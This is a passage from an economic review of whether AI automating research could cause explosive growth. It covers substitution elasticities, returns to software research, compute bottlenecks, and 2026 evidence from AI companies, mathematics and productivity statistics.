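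At its recent pace of growth, the world's stock of AI computing power rises tenfold in less than two years. If σ is 0.3, AI would have to take over four-fifths of the remaining human tasks in that time for human work to keep up, and then four-fifths of what was left in the next two years. This is the best argument that weak links will slow an explosion down, and it does not depend on pessimism about the technology. Buying more chips is enough to multiply machine labour, but AI has to learn each new task.

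But the human part doesn't have to keep up completely. In the network of software, chips, other research and production, growth explodes once each doubling of AI labour raises effective labour in every sector by more than 0.13 doublings. With σ below one, that means automating at more than 13% of the full pace. At 13%, each tenfold rise in AI labour would remove 14% of the remaining human tasks if σ = 0.5, or 19% if σ = 0.3, which is far easier than removing four-fifths of them. This low target depends on the very high returns that Davidson and colleagues assume for chip research. If chips were no easier to improve than technology in general, the 19% would become 43%. Automation would also have to continue at this pace with every further tenfold rise in AI labour, in factories and hospitals as well as in software.

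Weak links delay and slow a growth explosion, but they prevent one only if the list of tasks left to humans stops shrinking. Economists like Jones and Tonetti and their critics disagree mainly about whether the list will keep shrinking, and how fast.

### Whether the past pace is a guide

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on an investment blog, disputes this. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, and attributes almost all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general labour. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, σ would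 hardly matter, because the scarce inputs would no longer be human.

The post's strongest point is that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of task had much effect on the economy. The automation rate for tools built for one job, such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets, may be a poor guide to the rate for a machine that can move to the next job by itself. The blogger's evidence for a faster rate is mainly the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. But most of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti have in mind are physical or personal. The evidence is thinner for these, and the blogger simply asserts that the trend will carry over to physical work.

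Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that research in the model improves machines at all tasks together, whereas firms would aim research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough is most profitable. This is a fair criticism of the equations but a weaker one of the forecast, because firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the measured rate of 1.7% a year already includes whatever they achieved by acting on it.

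Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment, to offset the slow growth of human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at any task they have learned, so a digital worker is in effect a better machine. Adding one would change the forecast only if it learned the remaining tasks sooner. Two other suggestions could matter more. AI may help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would lower β, and it may make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. For example, a doctor with an AI assistant may see more patients. The model rules this out by assuming that computers never make people better at the tasks they still do.

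Economists who expect AI to become extremely capable still disagree with the blogger's timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but call growth above 10% within the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, which is at least double the historical American rate. In the journal version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in summer 2026, Jones writes that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

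*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Jones co-wrote soon afterwards, includes a much faster case among its three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper gives them no probabilities. They do show that, even with weak links, assuming faster automation is enough to reach 15% growth. Such growth need not be explosive in the mathematical sense, since replacing a large part of the workforce within a few years raises output quickly for as long as the replacement lasts.

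### How well economists know σ

Jones and Tonetti cannot measure substitution between tasks directly, so they start from estimates of substitution between capital and labour. Economists estimate this from how the mix of machines and workers changes as their relative cost changes. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many such estimates by Gechert and colleagues, which argues for an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7 in 2021, and Alwyn Young found 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025.

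These figures are upper limits for σ. When wages rise, firms change the mix of tasks they use and also hand some tasks over to machines. The figures measure both responses, but σ covers only the change in mix. For this reason Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3, which they had lowered to 0.2 by July 2026, according to Bayesian Investor. The case for a value below one is strong, and the falling income share of computers independently supports it. The choice between 0.2 and 0.5 is much less certain, and it makes a large difference, since automating all cognitive work adds 11% to output at 0.2 and 50% at 0.5.

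Applying the estimates to research is a larger step. They describe how businesses combine machines and workers to make goods and services, mostly in response to moderate changes in cost. Nobody has observed what happens when one input becomes a thousand times more plentiful, and σ is assumed constant over that range to keep the mathematics tractable. Scientists may also be able to rearrange their work more than a car plant can, by replacing some experiments with simulations or choosing questions that need little human judgement. Over time, that would make σ higher in research than in production. But a drug trial lasts as long as patients take to get better, and no amount of analysis replaces it. The closest direct evidence comes from AI companies, which choose every year between hiring researchers and buying computing power.

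## Whether better software alone can sustain acceleration

A new chip factory takes years to build, but a company can use a better AI system as soon as it has trained and tested it. The fastest proposed feedback loop therefore runs through software alone, with the number of chips fixed. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that AI systems use.

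In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the condition for acceleration with an example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers, the second takes a month and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

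The dividing line between acceleration and slowdown is r = 1, where each doubling of software takes exactly twice as much work as the last. With λ = 1, each doubling raises software's growth rate by about 12% at r = 1.2 and cuts it by about 16% at r = 0.8. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. Starting from that pace, a thousandfold improvement would take about three years at r = 1.2 and twelve years at r = 0.8.

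Automation would also speed up research immediately, whatever the value of r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million top researchers, assuming expert-level AI systems would need no more computing power to run than today's. If software doubled in the first month after automation and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year.

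### Estimates of r for software

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for chess programs and several other kinds of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method to three fields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead measured the cost of running AI systems, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can run.

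| Software | Year of estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 2024 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (optimization problems) | 2024 | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 2024 | 3.5 | – |
| Computer vision | 2024 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2025 | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2025 | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–2.7 |
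| Language models, training | 2025 | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Language models, running | 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for training language models excludes values below one. The chess estimate rests on better data than the AI estimates, because programmers have tracked the playing strength of successive versions. For the AI fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress, which they assumed was constant.

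Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software initially doubles every four and a half months. They calculate that progress would then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust only the ratio of λ to β. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years if λ were 1 and almost four if it were 0.5.

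Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates by judgement. They first raise them to a range of 1 to 4, because the data leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double r. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and a software-only loop would not. These adjustments are larger than most of the differences between the estimates.

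Tadepalli questions a more basic assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI systems improve in two ways. They must become cheaper to run, which increases the number of AI researchers, and they must learn to do more kinds of research task, or the remaining human tasks will hold progress back. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and both returns must exceed one.

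The central estimate of the return is 3.45 for new tasks, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. For running costs, it is only 1.07, because efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while AI companies' staff has grown about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

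### Why research effort is hard to measure

Software is improving quickly, but to estimate r we also need to know how much effort went into that progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, points out that a large increase in researchers or chips can produce rapid progress even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

Companies publish little about their research effort, so Ho and Whitfill counted academic papers on language processing. Their count misses ideas from other fields. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which owe much to work on computer vision. But adding all computer vision papers would include many that have nothing to do with language models.

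Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the inputs at one company, OpenAI. Each year from 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. Counting staff alone would raise it to 1.3. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly, so including that effort would also raise r.

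The growth in computing power creates another problem. Some improvements help only large models, so researchers may have found them because they had more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with progress that depended on chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips than in the historical data.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their own calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

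### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers may have far more ideas than they can test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this objection into the idea production function by replacing research effort with a combination of two inputs:

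dA/dt = F(K, L)^λ·A^(1−β)

F(K, L) = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the number of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A while K stays fixed. Whether progress accelerates then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers.

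| σ | Condition for acceleration | If γ is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r > 1/(1−γ) | r > 3 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | β < 0 |

When σ is above one, enough researchers can make up for the lack of chips, so the usual threshold applies. When σ is exactly one, only part of research effort grows with software, so r has to be higher. Ho and Whitfill use the share of research spending that goes to computing power to estimate that γ is about two-thirds. They conclude that their estimates of r should be divided by three, which puts them all below one.

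When σ is below one, fixed computing power caps research effort. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if β is below zero, meaning that research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone would already be producing an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff as relative prices changed, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that they were replacing researchers with chips. The estimate of σ is 2.58.

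But the largest models also grew, and experiments at nearly that scale became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing a company's total computing power with the number of these frontier experiments it could run. The price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments. This suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with researchers, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

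Random error can't explain the gap between the two estimates. Their standard errors, which allow for errors in the data, are 0.66 for the higher estimate and 0.42 for the lower, so the two lie clearly on opposite sides of 1. The result depends on whether the size of frontier experiments matters.

The data can't settle that question. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, and the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how staff numbers varied. The staff figures also include people who don't do research. However, taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate greatly, which should not have happened if only total computing power mattered.

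### Ways around a shortage of chips

Even if σ is below one, the ceiling on research effort could be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, calculates that at ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. But the ceiling falls quickly as σ falls. Giving computing power and researchers equal weights reproduces the 30-fold figure, and with those weights progress could be at most twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and 1.35 times as fast at σ = 0.3.

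Chan and colleagues argue that the speed-up could be large because progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had only a tenth of their researchers. That conclusion does not follow if σ is low. At σ = 0.5, with equal weights, losing nine-tenths of the researchers would cut the pace of progress by more than 80%, but adding any number of researchers could at most double it.

A stronger reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers learned to train a model the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size. In the production function, A would then multiply K as well as L. Doubling A would double both inputs, and therefore research effort, whatever the value of σ, so the threshold would return to r = 1.

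Better software alone can sustain acceleration only if researchers can learn what they need from models that don't grow. Companies usually use efficiency gains to train more capable models, so a frontier experiment takes as much of their computing power as before. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether companies must keep experimenting at that scale.

Researchers might instead predict the behavior of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Whitfill and Wu show that if experiments become a thousand times smaller and that ratio then stays fixed, the number of useful experiments gets a one-time increase and the condition for acceleration does not change. For progress to keep accelerating at a low σ, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the large models.

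Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to choose and run experiments better by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping runs once the result is clear, and learning more from each result. These gains could be large, but to sustain acceleration they would have to continue as the number of AI researchers grew. AI researchers could also concentrate on work that takes little computing power, such as building better tools for existing models.

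Small experiments may not be enough to find the most useful algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Tadepalli cites an analysis which found that algorithms became about 6,900 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023, and that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Counting only that factor of 2.6 would put r at about 0.1. This is probably too low for a software-only loop, since researchers with today's chips could still find improvements that work at today's scale.

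The longest training runs also take three months or more. Burtsev shows that this delay limits the speed of feedback however much research a company does. If each improvement leads to another 1.2 times as large after a six-month development cycle, the gains grow by at most 44% a year. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable system.

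### Forethought's probabilities

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the probability that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself once AI does all the work in it: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Forethought calls the document a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements rather than model outputs.

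The 50% figure for software rests on an r of around 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjustments for new capabilities and limited computing power. It is close to Tadepalli's 49%, but this is weak support because both estimates rely on much of the same evidence about past software progress. The figure also depends on companies finding ways around a chip shortage. If σ is close to zero for frontier experiments, 50% is far too high.

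For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical r of about 5 and reduces it to 3 to count only the human thinking in research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips can run more capable AI systems as well as more of them, and lowers it to about 4 because returns fall over time. The probability is only 65% despite this high r, partly because experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching their physical limits.

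The argument about chip production depends less on past data. It applies the reasoning about fully automated production to chip factories. Once robots do all the work, including building more robots, any improvement in the robots is enough for acceleration, unless raw materials become much harder to obtain.

The returns of the loops add up, as in the network of research sectors, so Forethought gives higher probabilities for combinations, about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. None of these figures accounts for regulation or other human decisions that might slow progress, and Forethought puts the overall likelihood of acceleration lower.

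## What automating research has done so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research at the companies that build them. In the growth models, the economy takes off only if this automation speeds up research and faster research raises output across the whole economy. There is good evidence that machines do more of the work, mixed evidence on whether research has sped up, and almost no evidence of faster economic growth.

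Automation gives research a one-time boost even when returns to research are low. We could conclude that the returns are high enough for an explosion only if the growth rate kept rising after the automated share of research had stopped rising.

### The share of research that machines do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table gives more rates from the report, as relayed by iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

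| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

None of these rates is the automated share in the growth models, because OpenAI measures success only on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better AI models may not explain all of the improvement. This could bias the trend in either direction, because researchers learn what agents are good at but also try harder tasks as the AI models improve. If the true share were 46%, software research would contribute about 0.46 to the sum that has to exceed one in the growth model by Davidson and colleagues.

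Agents that succeed about half the time also leave people with a lot to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Unlike benchmark tasks, much real research lacks clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

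By October, the agents used by OpenAI's researchers did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. People still came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed some ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one specialist credited it with important insights.

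Two recent tests of whether AI can choose what to work on had contrasting results. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among people. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

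*TasteVal* scores results, while *TASTE* scores agreement with human opinion on questions that no experiment has yet settled. If a shortage of chips limits AI research, the *TasteVal* result matters more, since choosing experiments better has the same effect as having more chips. The models' efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. We can't tell from a year of doublings how far this will go, but the gain must eventually level off because every experiment takes some computing power.

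### Whether AI research has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best public record of AI progress. It is designed so that exponential improvement in capabilities appears as a straight line. If improvements in AI were speeding up further improvement, the line would bend upwards.

Progress in the best AI score has sped up at least once. Epoch AI dates a 90% increase in the rate of improvement to April 2024, around the time companies began to focus on models that reason through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without this kind of reasoning. AI systems did little AI research in 2024, so automation can't explain most of that change. It looks like a one-time speedup from a new training method, after which progress was steady again.

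Progress may have sped up again over the past year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later. That is a gain of 20 points in a year, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's trend, but the margin of error on the first score alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend.

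Anthropic's figures show a larger change. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the index, whose slope has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup.

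METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's other reservations. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster.

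Naam points out that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for part of this period. A company can improve faster than the frontier by adopting what others have already worked out. This may be why the best public scores and OpenAI's internal scores have sped up less than Anthropic's.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are much higher. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly in informal polls, and a person who works 12 times as fast may lose much of the gain waiting for experiments.

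Gains in code output also lead to smaller gains in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did, and that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In July, a researcher at METR (2026) calculated that the extra code implied 2.3 to 2.7 times as much output per researcher. That figure could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if much of the code would not have been worth a person's time. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos, it put the effect on its research and development as a whole at "well short of" a doubling.

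### How much of the speed-up comes from chips

METR excluded faster growth in training compute as a cause, but companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. The argument uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

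software progress per year ∝ L^0.55·K^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for research. If both inputs grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and computing power for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI labour explains less than half of the acceleration.

The same formula gives another estimate of the gain from AI. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Losing 40% of the staff would slow progress to 0.6^0.55, or 76%, of its former pace, so agents worth that much speed up research by about 32%. The answer about computing power implies a speedup of 17%.

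METR's attribution implies a much larger effect at Anthropic. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli's lower share gives about 1.3, close to the higher of the two estimates for OpenAI. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates aren't independent, because both calculations rely on Greenblatt's exponents. The OpenAI answers are also guesses about a hypothetical trade.

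OpenAI gives automation less credit for its own progress than METR gives it for Anthropic's. OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

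Extra chips for research speed up progress only as long as their number keeps growing. A company can shift computing power to research until research uses nearly all of it, and then it has to buy or rent more. With Greenblatt's exponents, better software on a fixed stock of chips can sustain acceleration only if r, the returns to research, is above 1.8. Most estimates of r for AI software are lower.

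Even if METR is right about the cause, a year of faster progress is weak evidence about r. If AI did all the research, chips were no constraint, and r were 1.2, each doubling of software quality would raise its growth rate by about 12%, so software that tripled in a year would be improving about 20% faster by the end. Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, so most of that increase must come from the additional research effort, which speeds up progress at any value of r. So far the evidence fits a one-time gain, or a series of them as each new model takes over more tasks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that assessment.

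The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, draw a stronger conclusion. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), they all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast is only as reliable as that estimate's separation of the effects of AI from those of more chips and staff.

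### Mathematics

Mathematics shows the clearest increase in finished results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 people or machines have resolved. The count for the previous six months was 32, a yearly rate about 16 times the earlier record of four in a full year. Disproofs by counterexample made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although they might seem the easiest kind of result for a machine to find.

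Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage that mathematicians chose them long before AI solved any. A count of all new theorems would be much less informative, because AI can produce unlimited true statements that nobody cares about. But each famous problem counts once, however useful its answer, so the count can't serve as the level of technology in the idea production function.

Mathematics is also well suited to automation. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, usually with far less computation than it takes to find one. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time. In most other sciences, testing an idea requires an experiment, which may take months and a laboratory. AI research lies in between, since researchers can measure whether a new method works but may need many chips to do so.

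The jump also came suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to one model, and answers to long-standing questions followed one after another. He thinks research on pretraining could see a similar run of results as early as 2027.

This pattern suggests that the new model could suddenly solve a backlog of problems that had been just out of reach. At the current pace, the remaining 68 problems in the top 100 would run out in about 13 months, so the rate for this list can't keep rising for long even if AI keeps improving. To tell whether mathematical progress is accelerating, we would have to see how quickly AI solves the problems that mathematicians pose next. Most proofs also don't help improve the next AI system, so progress in mathematics does little to speed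 up AI research.

### Software outside the AI companies

Programmers in other companies now produce much more code, but the number of finished products has risen far less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, similarly reports that lines of code rose more than tenfold, with a much smaller effect on releases. A release is often an intermediate step, so the effect on products people use may be smaller still.

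*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) doubled. The share of changes that the firm later undid did not rise, so the extra work was not obviously worse. But developers could also have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of the order.

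Weak links can explain the gap between code and releases. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work on a release, such as deciding what to build, is 0.5. If coding became 2.8 times as productive and releases rose by 30%, coding must have been about 36% of the original cost of a release. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only about 56%. This kind of gain happens only once unless AI also takes over the rest of the work.

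### Productivity and output

Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* reports that the US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 and output per hour by about 1.9%. The productivity figure, estimated from output and hours worked, is just below the long-run average of about 2%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, which Moll and Imas dispute. World growth was 3.5% in 2025, within the range of the previous three years, so there has been no such rise so far.

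Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) and found that AI has had small effects on total productivity. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase began before companies adopted the current kind of AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

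AI has a much more visible effect on investment. The economist Jason Furman estimates that data centres and related spending accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although his estimate does not subtract imported equipment such as chips. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded the effect of such investment. Building data centres raises output while the spending is increasing, but it speeds up growth permanently only if the machines later do enough useful work, including research.

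A modest acceleration in research would be hard to see in these figures. If AI had raised effective research effort by 30% in every field, not just software, technology that had been growing by 1.3% a year would at first grow by about 1.7%. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so economists would need many years of data to detect the difference. Steady economic growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with a modest acceleration, but it rules out the very large effects that some of the laboratories' internal numbers might suggest.

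### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposes looking at several indicators together. He considers two ways computing could make growth explosive. Consumers might spend more and more of their income on the goods whose productivity rises fastest. Or information capital, such as computers and software, might replace other inputs so easily that nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Both require an elasticity of substitution above one, and each should show up in economic statistics well before output explodes.

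Nordhaus found a few of these signs, such as a rising capital share, but concluded that a singularity was not near. The table shows more recent US figures for five of his indicators.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | About 1.9% in 2025, near the long-run average | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | 42% of business income in 2023, against an average of 35% since 1950 | Slowly |
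| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Investment in data centres has surged | Probably |
| Information capital gets cheaper at an increasing rate | Prices of memory chips and some other inputs to data centres have risen | No |
| Spending shifts towards the fastest-improving goods | Computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% | No |

The rise in chip prices is the newest of these signs. Companies are bidding up prices because they expect AI to earn far more than it does now. But for as long as they last, higher prices weaken the feedback from output to AI labour, because a given amount of output buys fewer chips.

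Carollo and colleagues note that AI companies already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. If that fraction kept growing while the cost of a given amount of AI work fell, the last row of the table would be the first to change. People would be buying so much more AI that its share of their spending rose, which did not happen with computers over the past 25 years.

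## Physical, economic and social limits on acceleration

Even if machines did all the research, the economy would still need land, energy and time to build things, and people would still decide where machines may work. Forecasts need to estimate how much output could grow before it reached these limits. The limits could prevent a growth explosion by holding growth near 5% a year from the start, or they could end one only after output had risen a thousandfold.

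### Land, minerals and energy

Suppose that production also uses a natural resource, F, whose quantity never changes:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α−μ)·F^μ

The exponent μ is the share of income that goes to the resource's owners. If resources receive 0.1 of income, capital 0.3 and labour 0.6, then once capital has caught up, doubling the labour supply gives 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, doublings of output instead of one. In the network model by Davidson and colleagues, this resource share raises the threshold, the fraction of work that AI must take over in every sector, from 13.3% to 13.7%. The change is small because most of the feedback in that model comes from research on chips and software. If chips were no easier to improve than other technology, the threshold would rise from 35% to 38%.

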